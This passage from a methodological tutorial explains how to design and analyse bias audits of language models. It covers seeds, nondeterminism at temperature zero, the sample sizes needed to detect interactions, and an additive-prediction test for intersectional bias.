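A tester who wants to compare stigma toward depression and schizophrenia needs a similar mix of race and gender within each condition, not just across the whole test. The stigma benchmark has three vignettes per condition, which is enough to include each race once but not to include equal numbers of men and women. Six vignettes per condition would cover every combination of race and gender once.

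### Which design fits which target

The table assumes the tester collects enough answers and chooses a suitable mix of people to average over. "Negligible" means small compared with the effect the study needs to detect.

| Design | Average over everyone | Average gap between two groups | Interaction of race and gender | Gap in one particular case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
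| Dropped levels | For the levels kept | For the levels kept | For the levels kept | For the levels kept |
| One attribute at a time | Only if effects add | Only if effects add; otherwise just the gap for the reference person | No | For the reference person |
| Chosen fraction | If the aliased interactions are negligible | If the aliased interactions are negligible | At resolution 5, if three-way and higher interactions are negligible | If every case uses the whole fraction and the aliased interactions are negligible |
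| Independent random draw for each case | Yes, but the mix may be uneven | Yes, with extra noise from differences between cases | Yes, as an average over cases | No |
| Balanced random draw | Yes | Yes, with extra noise from differences between cases | Yes, if all combinations occur | No |

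## What a fixed seed does and does not secure

To draw people at random, a computer uses a pseudo-random generator. This program turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same program with the same seed always produces the same sequence, so researchers report the seed to let others repeat their draws.

A bias test can use seeds for two unrelated purposes. A selection seed determines which people the tester describes to the model. Sankar and colleagues used 42 as the selection seed in the stigma benchmark. A generation seed determines the random choices the model makes while writing its answer. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, so a generation seed has no effect.

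Fixing one of these does not fix the others. Sankar and colleagues fixed the selection seed and set the temperature to zero. Young and Matthews didn't need a selection seed in their pain audit because they tested every combination. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and set the generation seed wherever they could.

### A repeatable draw can be unbalanced

Anyone with Sankar and colleagues' program can use the seed 42 to recreate the same 24 vignettes, but that doesn't make the 24 people a balanced group. Each condition has only three vignettes. If the program drew each combination independently and with equal chances, as the description suggests, these are the odds:

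| What can happen in a condition | Probability | Expected number of the eight conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only men or only women | 25% | 2.0 |
| No African American person | 30% | 2.4 |
| At least one of the three races missing | 78% | 6.2 |
| No African American woman | 58% | 4.6 |

The chance of drawing three men is (1/2)³ = 1/8, and the chance of drawing three women is the same, so a condition has a 1/4 chance of including only one gender. The chance that all eight conditions include both men and women is therefore only (3/4)⁸, or 10%. The chance that a condition has no African American person is (2/3)³ = 8/27, because all three draws must fall on the other two races.

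The full set of 24 people is likely to be more varied. It contains four people of each combination on average, and a given combination has about a 1% chance of never appearing.

Suppose a model's reasoning is stigmatizing 10 percentage points more often for men than for women in every condition. Drawing one person's gender at random then gives the result a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard deviation is 5/√3 = 2.9 points for the average of three people, and 2.9 × √2 = 4.1 points for the difference between two conditions with three people each. A false difference of 6.7 points or more would appear in 22% of comparisons, or about six of the 28 pairs that eight conditions make. The average over all 24 people varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 1 point from the draw.

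These are the odds before the draw. The actual draw may have been better or worse, and a reader can't work it out from the seed of 42 alone, because it also depends on the programming language, the order in which the program lists the combinations and any random numbers the program used earlier. The article doesn't list the 24 people, so a reader has to look them up in the released dataset.

A seed fixes a whole sequence of draws, so a program that sets the seed once and draws several times can get different people each time. The program might have drawn new people in this way for each model or way of prompting, which would also explain the fourth person in the example passages about schizophrenia. The models would then not all have been tested on the same people, and comparisons between them would be less reliable. The description of a single set of 24 vignettes makes this less likely.

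Reporting a seed also doesn't prove that the researchers used only one. Someone could try 20 seeds and publish the most convenient result, and others could still reproduce it. There is little reason to suspect this here, since the seed is 42, which programmers often choose as a joking reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

### What balancing or more seeds would add

A balanced draw would have reduced the problem at no extra cost. The table compares it with other options, again assuming a gender effect of 10 points that is the same for everyone:

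| Selection of people | Prompts per model | Standard deviation of the false difference between two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One seed, three independent draws per condition | 336 | 4.1 points |
| Balanced, with two men in half of the conditions and two women in the rest | 336 | 2.5 points |
| Two seeds, three independent draws each | 672 | 2.9 points |
| Balanced, with all six combinations in each condition | 672 | 0 |
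| Five seeds, three independent draws each | 1,680 | 1.8 points |
| Full crossing | 2,016 | 0 |

Adding seeds is an inefficient way to remove the imbalance. Five seeds cost 83% as much as the full crossing and still leave some of the error, while a balanced set of six people per condition removes it for 672 prompts. (If the gender effect differs between education levels, a little error can remain in the balanced set.)

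By repeating the test with several selection seeds, a researcher can see how much the ranking of conditions changes with the people drawn, which isn't possible with one seed. If eating disorders received the most stigma tags under each of five seeds, the choice of people would be unlikely to explain that result.

### How a shared generation seed sharpens a comparison

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the random choice that follows as a lookup. The probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, the random number generator supplies a number in that range, and the model writes the token whose interval contains it.

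In the loan example, the model approves 70% of White men and 65% of White women. If the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", the model says yes to the man when the random number is below 0.70 and to the woman when it is below 0.65. Prompts with the same seed get the same number, so the answers differ only when it falls between 0.65 and 0.70, which happens 5% of the time. With different seeds, the answers differ 44% of the time (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65), mostly by chance.

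Using the same seed for both prompts in a pair leaves the expected gap at 5 points but makes the estimate more precise. With 200 pairs, a new random number for each pair and the same probabilities in every case, it reduces the standard error from 4.7 points to 1.5.

The general formula follows from the variance of a difference. If X is the answer about the man and Y is the answer about the woman, then

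Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When both answers have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With separate seeds, ρ is zero once the case is fixed, so the variance is 2σ². In the loan example, the shared seed raises ρ to about 0.89, which reduces the variance by about 89%. Separate seeds would need about nine times as many answers to reach the same precision.

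Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the same result for computer simulations. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing gives the same precision as twice as many unpaired runs, and with 0.9 the same as ten times as many. Pairing brings no gain when the correlation is zero and makes the comparison less precise when it is negative. Sharma tested the method by adding a basic income to a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds with and without it. In one version, pairing made the confidence interval for the effect on output per person about ten times narrower. But the seed in that simulator controls the starting conditions and the whole learning process, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to language models.

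Other researchers have applied the idea to language models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives different models the same random numbers, so that sampling noise does not drive the differences in their scores. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to a bias test. It holds the random numbers fixed, changes part of the text and examines how the continuation changes. One of its applications is detecting bias.

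### Which models benefited in the pain audit

Young and Matthews paired every patient with the White man on the same case and seed. To check whether sharing a seed reduced noise, they divided how often two patients' answers differed with the same seed by how often they differed with different seeds. A ratio of 1 means the shared seed made no difference, and a lower ratio means it removed some of the noise. They left out outcomes with a noise floor below 5%, where there was little noise to remove.

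Ministral 3's answers differed between patients much less often when the seed was the same. With explicit labels on the six original cases, its decision on strong opioids differed in 19% of pairs with different seeds and 8% of pairs with the same seed. On the clinician-written cases, the share of pairs with different pain ratings fell from 50% to 10%.

The results for all 22 configurations that accepted a seed depend heavily on reasoning and on where the model ran:

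| Configurations | Number tested | Number that benefited | Range of median ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the researchers' own machine, little or no reasoning | 7 | 7 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| Hosted by a provider, little or no reasoning | 8 | 4 | 0.53 to 1.03 |
| Reasoning on or at high effort | 7 | 0 | 0.95 to 1.06 |

Pairing helped some models a great deal, most of all Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning off, followed by Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3. The four hosted configurations it did not help were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B at low effort. The median ratio over all the outcomes checked was 0.89, not far below the 0.93 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam. Those two models could not use a seed at all, so any departure from 1 in their ratio must be chance.

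Long outputs may explain why reasoning models gained nothing from a fixed seed. Once two answers differ by a word, the same random number may produce unrelated next words in each. If one chain of reasoning is also a few tokens longer, the two final yes-or-no answers use different random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations of disease, where one extra infection changes which random numbers all later events receive. Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 67 tokens per answer without reasoning and 612 with it, and its ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.95.

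Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote only 56 tokens per answer and still did not benefit. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services offer a seed but promise only to try to make output repeatable. Young and Matthews required providers to accept the seed, but they never checked directly whether it worked by sending the same prompt and seed twice.

That repeat would also supply the right noise floor for same-seed comparisons. Ministral 3's noise floor of 17% comes from different seeds, while the 8% for different patients comes from the same seed. Comparing the two would absurdly suggest that changing the patient makes the model more consistent. If a seed works perfectly, the same prompt and seed always give the same answer, so the floor is zero and any difference comes from the changed words. The tester still needs a comparison with paraphrases.

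### Why different cases need different seeds

The man and the woman in each case should share a generation seed, and each case should have a different seed. In the loan example, suppose a tester uses one seed for 200 similar cases. Every case then gets the same random number. If that number is 0.68, the model approves all 200 men and rejects all 200 women. If it is 0.40, the model approves everyone. The measured gap is either 100 percentage points or zero, and adding more cases with the same seed does not make it more accurate.

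The effect is weaker in real cases because their probabilities differ, but it does occur. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions 30 to 100 times. When every answer had its own seed, none of 12 runs showed a detectable tendency for groups of questions to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in one pass shared a seed, such groups appeared. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the questions grouped largely by the letter of the correct answer, because a random number that selected "B" did so in many questions at once.

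Young and Matthews reused the same three seeds for all 50 clinician-written cases, so their cases may not have been fully independent. Comparing patients within a case removes part of the noise that cases share, but it is unclear how much remained. A tester can avoid the problem by calculating the seed from the case number and the repetition, for example 1,000 × case + repetition, and using that seed for every version of the case.

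Random numbers in the statistical analysis need similar care. Young and Matthews calculated p-values by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. At first, all comparisons drew on one sequence of random numbers, so adding a model changed the random numbers used for the others. One corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044, crossing the usual threshold for significance, even though its data had not changed. They solved this by giving each comparison its own seed and increasing the number of random sign patterns from 10,000 to 200,000. Fixing the original seed would have made one of the two p-values repeatable but not more accurate.

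### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Sankar and colleagues set the temperature to zero "to ensure deterministic outputs". This removes the random choice of tokens, but the token probabilities can still vary slightly from run to run. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) reports that the same prompt can produce different text at temperature zero, depending on whether the model processes it alone or with other prompts.

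The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a great many numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores of the possible tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may then differ.

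Even with a fixed seed, a language model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that this is usually not the reason. Repeating the same large calculation on one processor gave exactly the same result every time.

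Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the changed software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

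Testers who run a model themselves can get this kind of repeatability in the serving software SGLang by using a similar method, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They also need to keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can change the answers too, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

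Sankar and colleagues used Amazon's hosted Bedrock service and allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and explanation, so their outputs were probably not fully repeatable. They also reran a few refused prompts at a temperature of 0.2, which reintroduces some randomness. A switch from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" is harmless in a biography, but their test scores the wording itself, so a different phrase could gain or lose a stigma tag. One-word answers are less likely to vary because they have few places to diverge. A researcher can measure the remaining noise by repeating some of the prompts.

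Running every version of a case under the same conditions also helps. During the pain audit, another job was using the researchers' machine when one model loaded, so the model ran partly on a slower processor for the first 21 of 50 cases. Young and Matthews reloaded it only between cases, so all versions of each case still ran on the same setup.

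## How to detect an interaction, and how much data it takes

Suppose a model approves loan applications at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Black | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The model approves White women 10 percentage points less often than White men, and Black men 10 points less often than Black women. But men and women have the same average approval rate, and so do Black and White applicants, so the main effects of race and gender are both zero. A tester who examines one attribute at a time will find no bias, however many answers the test collects.

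The interaction is 70 − 60 − 60 + 70 = 20 points. This is the difference between the two gender gaps, since men are 10 points ahead among White applicants and 10 points behind among Black applicants. If a reduced design left out Black women, adding the separate effects of race and gender would predict an approval rate of 50% for them, which is 20 points too low.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe an extreme version in which a program accepts only Black men and White women. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each gender. They also found that standard models trained on real data treated such subgroups unfairly. In practice, opposite effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but partial cancellation can easily make a main effect too small to detect.

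### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a tester collects N independent answers, a quarter of them for each combination, and each answer has variance σ². An average of n answers then has variance σ²/n. The main effect of gender is the difference between two averages of N/2 answers each, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 answers each. Variances add up whether we add or subtract the averages, so the total is

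4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The variance is four times as large for the interaction as for the main effect, so an interaction of the same size takes four times as much data to detect. These are the totals needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect when approval rates are near 50%:

| Effect | Size | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average gender gap | 10 points | 780 |
| Interaction twice as large | 20 points | 780 |
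| Interaction of the same size | 10 points | 3,100 |
| Interaction half as large | 5 points | 12,500 |

The last row needs 16 times as much data as the first. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers half the main effect a reasonable default for the size of an interaction. With an average gender gap of 10 points, this would mean a gap of 12.5 points in one racial group and 7.5 in the other. The factor of 16 depends on this assumption and doesn't apply to effects that cancel out. In the opening example, a tester needs only about 700 answers, or 176 per combination, to detect the 20-point interaction, but has to include all four combinations and compare them.

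A test designed to detect main effects will usually miss a modest interaction. With 780 answers, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gender gap but only a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction. Gelman points out that the few studies that find a significant interaction will greatly exaggerate it. In this example, their estimates would average about 17 points.

Showing that an interaction is small is just as hard. If race and gender don't interact at all, a tester needs about 13,700 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is under 5 points. Very few bias tests therefore have enough data to justify leaving out a combination on the grounds that the effects of race and gender simply add together.

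Some researchers claim an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in another. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this shortcut among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions. Suppose the gender gap is 10 points among White applicants and 6 among Black applicants, each with a standard error of 4. Only the 10-point gap is significant. But the difference between the gaps is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, so there is no good evidence that the gaps differ.

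Interactions among three attributes take even more data to detect. The tester has to compare eight combinations, which raises the variance to 64σ²/N. Detecting a three-way interaction of 10 points therefore takes about 12,500 answers, the same number as for a two-way interaction of 5 points.

Testing all four combinations in every case can greatly reduce the cost. Suppose again that a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between cases and 5 between repeated runs, and that the interaction is the same in every case. The tester can afford 800 answers:

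| Design | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|
| 800 cases, one person each | 2.9 points |
| 200 cases, all four people each | 0.7 points |

With one person per case, the tester would need about 17 times as many answers to match the precision of the full crossing.

Readers can also misread main effects in a regression table. Software often codes the levels of an attribute as 0 and 1. In the opening example, with men and White people coded as 0, the coefficient for women is −10. This is the gender gap among White applicants only, not a general penalty for women. If the levels are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient is the average gap across racial groups, which is zero. The interaction is 20 points under both codings.

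### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

Suppose a different model approves 98% of White men, 90% of White women, 90% of Black men and 75% of Black women. White women and Black men are each approved at a rate 8 percentage points lower than White men. Adding those two gaps predicts a rate of 82% for Black women, which is 7 points higher than their actual rate.

The same rates can also be compared as odds, the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. The odds are 49 for White men and 9 for both White women and Black men, so being Black or being a woman divides the odds by 5.4. If both effects applied in full to Black women, their odds would be 1.65, an approval rate of 62%. Their actual rate is 75%, 13 points higher. Black women therefore face a larger penalty than expected when it is measured in percentage points, but a smaller one when it is measured in odds.

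Researchers usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns division into subtraction. Log-odds are a natural scale for language models because a model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If it chooses only between "yes" and "no", the log-odds of "yes" are the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Race and gender might each change this difference by a fixed amount, and their effects would then add in log-odds but not in approval rates.

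The choice of scale matters most near 0% or 100%. In the first loan example, with rates of 70%, 65%, 60% and 55%, the race and gender effects add exactly in percentage points and nearly add in log-odds, where the gender gap is 0.23 among White applicants and 0.20 among Black applicants.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. A reported interaction therefore means little unless the researcher names the scale. They recommend always checking differences in risk, because these show how many people an effect reaches. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, but treating 100 people cures three more in the first group and six more in the second.

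For the same reason, percentage points are better for counting lost loans or jobs. Log-odds may be more useful for studying how a model reaches its decisions. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* advises reporting both scales when both are defensible.

No change of scale can remove the interaction in the opening example. On any scale that keeps the rates in order, men will still be ahead among White applicants and women among Black applicants, so the two gender gaps can't be equal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such a crossover "nonremovable". Other interactions in a two-by-two table disappear on some scale, though it may not be one anybody would want to use.

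#### How rounding creates an interaction

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and effects that are additive before rounding can interact after it. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a described person has a hidden score of 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 become a 3. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3.

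A yes-or-no answer at temperature zero is an even cruder form of rounding. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" is 62% for White men, 56% for White women, 55% for Black men and 49% for Black women. The gender gap is 6 points for both races, so the probabilities show no interaction. But the model answers "no" only for Black women, because only their probability is below 50%, and the interaction in its answers is 100 points.

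This interaction is real for the applicants, since only Black women are rejected, but it doesn't show that the model has a special association with Black women. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that linear models of yes-or-no outcomes can produce very high rates of false interactions. Here too, a difference in approval rates can be real and still misrepresent the underlying scores.

Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* recommends ordered-probit models for answers in ordered categories. These models estimate a hidden continuous score and the cut points that divide it into answers, so a researcher can check whether the effects of race and gender add on the hidden score, before it is rounded to a category. The result still depends on the distribution assumed for the hidden scores.

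### Why "worse than either attribute alone" is not enough

Many audits of language models report intersectional bias, meaning bias specific to a combination of attributes, when the combination fares worse than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues call this criterion the single-attribute baseline and show that separate effects that simply add up are enough to meet it. These audits never compare the combination with the sum of its separate effects.

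In the additive loan example, the approval rate for White women is 5 points below that for White men, the rate for Black men is 10 points below, and the rate for Black women is 15 points below. Since 15 is more than 5 and more than 10, the rule flags Black women. The gap is large and the tester should report it, but it is not an interaction, because the tester could have predicted it without testing Black women, by adding the other two gaps.

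The rule can also miss a real interaction. In the opening example, Black women have the same approval rate as White men, so there is no gap to flag.

With several outcomes, additive effects satisfy the rule even more easily. Suppose a model rates a Hindu man's anxiety and depression. Changing him to a woman adds 3 points of anxiety, and changing his religion to Muslim adds 4 points of depression. If the effects add, the Euclidean distance between a Muslim woman's ratings and his is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which is more than either change produces alone.

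To find out when this happens, write the effects of the two attributes as arrows u and v, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combination lies at u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v.

The rule flags the combination when the right-hand side is positive. The term u·v is positive when the angle between the arrows is below 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative above 90 degrees. If the arrows are equally long, the rule flags every additive combination with an angle below 120 degrees.

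Comparing each group with a neutral version has a related weakness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit of 13 models, tests for intersectional bias by comparing each of six race and gender groups with a résumé that has no name. On its own, this comparison can show that a model penalizes Black men, for instance, but not whether the penalty exceeds the sum of the effects of race and gender.

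Benchmark design has encouraged such simple comparisons. *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis* (Powers, Baldini and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier analyses compared only one to three factors at a time, typically without principled statistical tests. It proposes estimating the interactions among many factors, including features of the prompt and the model.

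### Comparing each group with an additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues built a test that compares each group with the sum of its separate effects. They generated 10,000 descriptions of fictitious Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Models answered 82 questions about each person's personality and mental health. The researchers assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to be compatible with caste, so the descriptions are a balanced random draw rather than a full crossing.

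They looked for interactions in pairs of levels, such as "transgender person" with "senior citizen". The dataset has 738 testable pairs with at least 50 people each. The test has five steps:

1. **Predict the answers.** Fit a regression with a separate effect for every level of all six attributes, but no interactions. Each person's prediction is the sum of a constant and six effects. Including all six prevents a mistake when, say, a pair happens to contain more poor people than usual.
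2. **Measure the distance.** Subtract the prediction from each person's actual answers, which leaves a residual for every question. Average the residuals over everyone in the pair, then take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives one distance for the whole set of questions.
3. **Simulate data without interactions.** Keep each person's prediction, but randomly flip the signs of that person's residuals. Do this 2,000 times, fitting the regression and measuring the distances again each time.
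4. **Adjust for group size.** Small groups have noisier averages, so express each distance in standard deviations above its average in the simulated data.
5. **Set one threshold for all pairs.** Record the largest adjusted distance in each simulated dataset. Flag a real pair only if its distance exceeds 95% of these maximums.

In the opening loan example, the regression predicts 65% for everyone, so the residual for Black women is 5 points. This is a quarter of the 20-point interaction because the regression spreads the discrepancy over all four combinations.

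Randomly flipping the signs of the residuals removes an interaction but keeps the main effects. Suppose the residuals of 100 Black women average +5 points. Random flips reverse the sign of about half of them, so the new average is close to zero. The main effects of race and gender stay in the predictions, which the flips don't change.

Earlier audits often use simulations that shuffle the demographic labels among people instead. Shuffling removes the main effects along with any interaction, so it tests whether race and gender matter at all. Such a test will easily flag a model that has two additive biases and no interaction.

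The single threshold is necessary because testing each of the 738 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 37 false flags on average. The threshold is meant to limit the chance of even one false flag in the whole search to 5%.

Another 47 combinations of caste and class had too few people to test, and the remaining groups defined by caste were small. The researchers therefore also tested one pairing of caste and class directly. They wrote four versions of each person's description, one for each combination, changing only the caste and class. This smaller test revealed an interaction that the main test had missed in most models.

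### How well the test works on synthetic data

Nobody knows which interactions exist in a real model, so Rahul and colleagues created data for which they knew the answer. They rebuilt the answers of three models from the overall average, the average effect of each level and each person's residual with a random sign. This kept the main effects and removed the interactions. In other datasets, they added interactions of known size. The table gives results for nine scores calculated from the answers:

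| Measure | Simulated data for comparison | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Added interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute baseline | Labels shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute baseline | Main effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from additive prediction | Main effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

Shuffling caused nearly all of the false flags, since the single-attribute baseline produced very few once the simulated data kept the main effects. But the baseline then missed two-thirds of the real interactions. It did particularly badly when an interaction affected different outcomes than the main effects did. For one size of interaction, the baseline found 43% of those that pointed in the same direction as the main effects and none of those at right angles to them. The new test found 38% and 53%, respectively.

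The 84% probably overstates how well the test detects interactions, because the added interactions copied a pattern that the same test had found in real models. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. With five randomly chosen pairs, the test found 95% of interactions of one standard deviation, 52% of those half as large and 2% of those one-fifth as large. Even 10,000 people are therefore too few to rule out small interactions in a search this wide.

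The false-flag rate of 8.7% is also above the 5% target, but it comes from only 150 datasets. In checks with 500 datasets per setting, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

Rounded answers were a bigger problem. When the researchers rounded the synthetic answers to questionnaire categories, the test flagged at least one pair in 40% of datasets with no added interaction. Some of these flags were correct in a sense, because rounding itself had created a detectable interaction. Excluding those pairs reduced the rate to 20%. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate fell to between 3.0% and 6.5%. The test therefore seems to detect real interactions in the answers, but these may not reflect interactions in the underlying scores.

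### Rival methods and pooling across small groups

The researchers ran several published methods on the rounded data as well. The last two columns describe datasets with very large added interactions, of two standard deviations:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Added interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from additive prediction | 20% | 78% | 72% |
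| Regression for each question, robust standard errors | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| Regression for each question, ordinary standard errors | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| Multilevel model (MAIHDA) | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| Permutation test of attribute pairs (PERMANOVA) | 73% | 73% | 2% |

PERMANOVA tests whether two attributes, such as gender and sexual orientation, interact anywhere. It can't identify which levels of those attributes are responsible, so its share of correct flags is very low.

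Separate regressions did much better on unrounded data. With standard errors that allow the noise to differ between groups, they had about the same false-flag rate as the new test. They found 97% of interactions that affected only one question, compared with 53% for the new test, which dilutes a single change across all the questions. However, about half of the regressions' flags in that comparison were wrong. For a test with one main outcome, such as loan approval, an ordinary regression with an interaction term is simpler and probably good enough.

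Another method, HInter, flags a case when changing two attributes together changes the answer but changing either one alone does not. The temperature-zero example meets this condition even though its hidden effects are additive. HInter flagged nearly every question in simulated additive data. It can still help find individual prompts that go wrong.

Multilevel models address the problem of small groups by pooling information. MAIHDA, which comes from research on health inequalities, starts with an additive prediction and estimates how far each combination departs from it. It then shrinks uncertain departures towards zero. In a simple version, the model multiplies the observed departure by

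τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the typical size of true departures, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the number of answers for the combination. Suppose τ is 5 points, σ is 50 points and the observed departure is 12 points:

| Answers for the combination | Share of the departure kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 50% | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 10.9 points |

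Pooling keeps a tester from fully trusting a dramatic result based on 20 answers. It usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can shrink a real interaction in a small group almost to nothing.

MAIHDA's poor result in the table doesn't show that pooling gives bad estimates. Rahul and colleagues ran it only on rounded data, and on just 30 datasets because it is slow. They also scored it on whether it avoided any false flags among 738 pairs, which it isn't designed to do.

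Pooling also cannot replace missing combinations. If a reduced design leaves out Black women, n is zero for that group, so the statistical model keeps none of the group's departure from the additive prediction. Its estimate for Black women is the additive prediction itself, however strongly race and gender interact.

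## How often attributes interact in tests of language models

Rahul and colleagues found few interactions when they applied their additive test to the real answers of 13 open models. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families and had up to 24 billion parameters. Each answered the 82 questions about all 10,000 fictitious Indian people. Rahul and colleagues combined the answers into nine scores: five personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. On these scores, the test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs of levels per model, or 3.0%. On the separate answers, which contain more information, it flagged an average of 55, or 7.5%.

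The single-attribute baseline gives very different results on the same answers. Between 75% and 83% of pairs were further from the average person than either of their attributes alone, about the same share as in synthetic data with no interactions. Even with a significance test based on shuffled labels, the baseline flagged 52 pairs per model. The additive test flagged only about nine of those pairs, so an auditor who relied on the baseline would have reported more than twice as many interactions as the additive test found, most of them in different pairs.

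### One unusual combination can cause many flags

A third of the flags are for pairs of a gender identity and a sexual orientation, although these 12 pairs make up less than 2% of those tested. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 13 models, and "man" interacted with "queer" in 12.

These are not three independent findings. Suppose a model gives everyone the same score except queer transgender people, who score 12 points higher. If every pair is equally common, an additive regression leaves these residuals:

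| | Heterosexual | Gay | Lesbian | Queer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Woman | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Transgender person | −2 | −2 | −2 | +6 |

One unusual group therefore produces departures in all 12 cells, and those in the rest of its row and column have the opposite sign. The real answers show a similar pattern. Models typically attributed more extraversion and less anxiety to queer transgender people than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest, and less extraversion and more anxiety to queer men and heterosexual transgender people. When the researchers added a separate term for queer transgender people to the regression, the interaction for queer men stayed significant in only four of the 12 models. The other departures among transgender people remained, so a single combination doesn't explain all of them.

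To confirm the main result, the researchers wrote four versions of each person's description that differed only in two labels. They did this for four contrasts, one of which made two small changes that they did not expect to interact. That contrast served as a yardstick:

| Labels changed | Median size of the interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeded the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
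| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle class to upper middle class (yardstick) | 0.47 | – |

The third contrast shows that a tester can miss an interaction by dropping levels of an attribute. A test that included only men and women would have found little interaction between gender and orientation in most models, because the large interaction appears only when the test includes transgender people.

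The interaction is small on any one score. A typical model gave a queer transgender person an anxiety score 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from the separate effects of the two labels. The direction of the interaction also depends on the prompt's wording. Of the 12 models tested with reworded prompts, seven gave lower anxiety scores than expected under the original wording, but only five did under one new wording and one under the other. The gender and orientation labels still interacted in most models, so it is much better established that these labels interact than in which direction.

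The researchers retested five models on a fresh sample of people, and about half of the flagged pairs were significant again. The other half may still be real interactions, because the fresh sample had 5,000 people instead of 10,000, which made the test more likely to miss weak ones.

### A caste and class interaction that the main test missed

The main test found few interactions involving caste, and no pair with a caste label was significant in more than four of the 13 models. A reader could easily conclude that the effects of caste usually add to those of other attributes.

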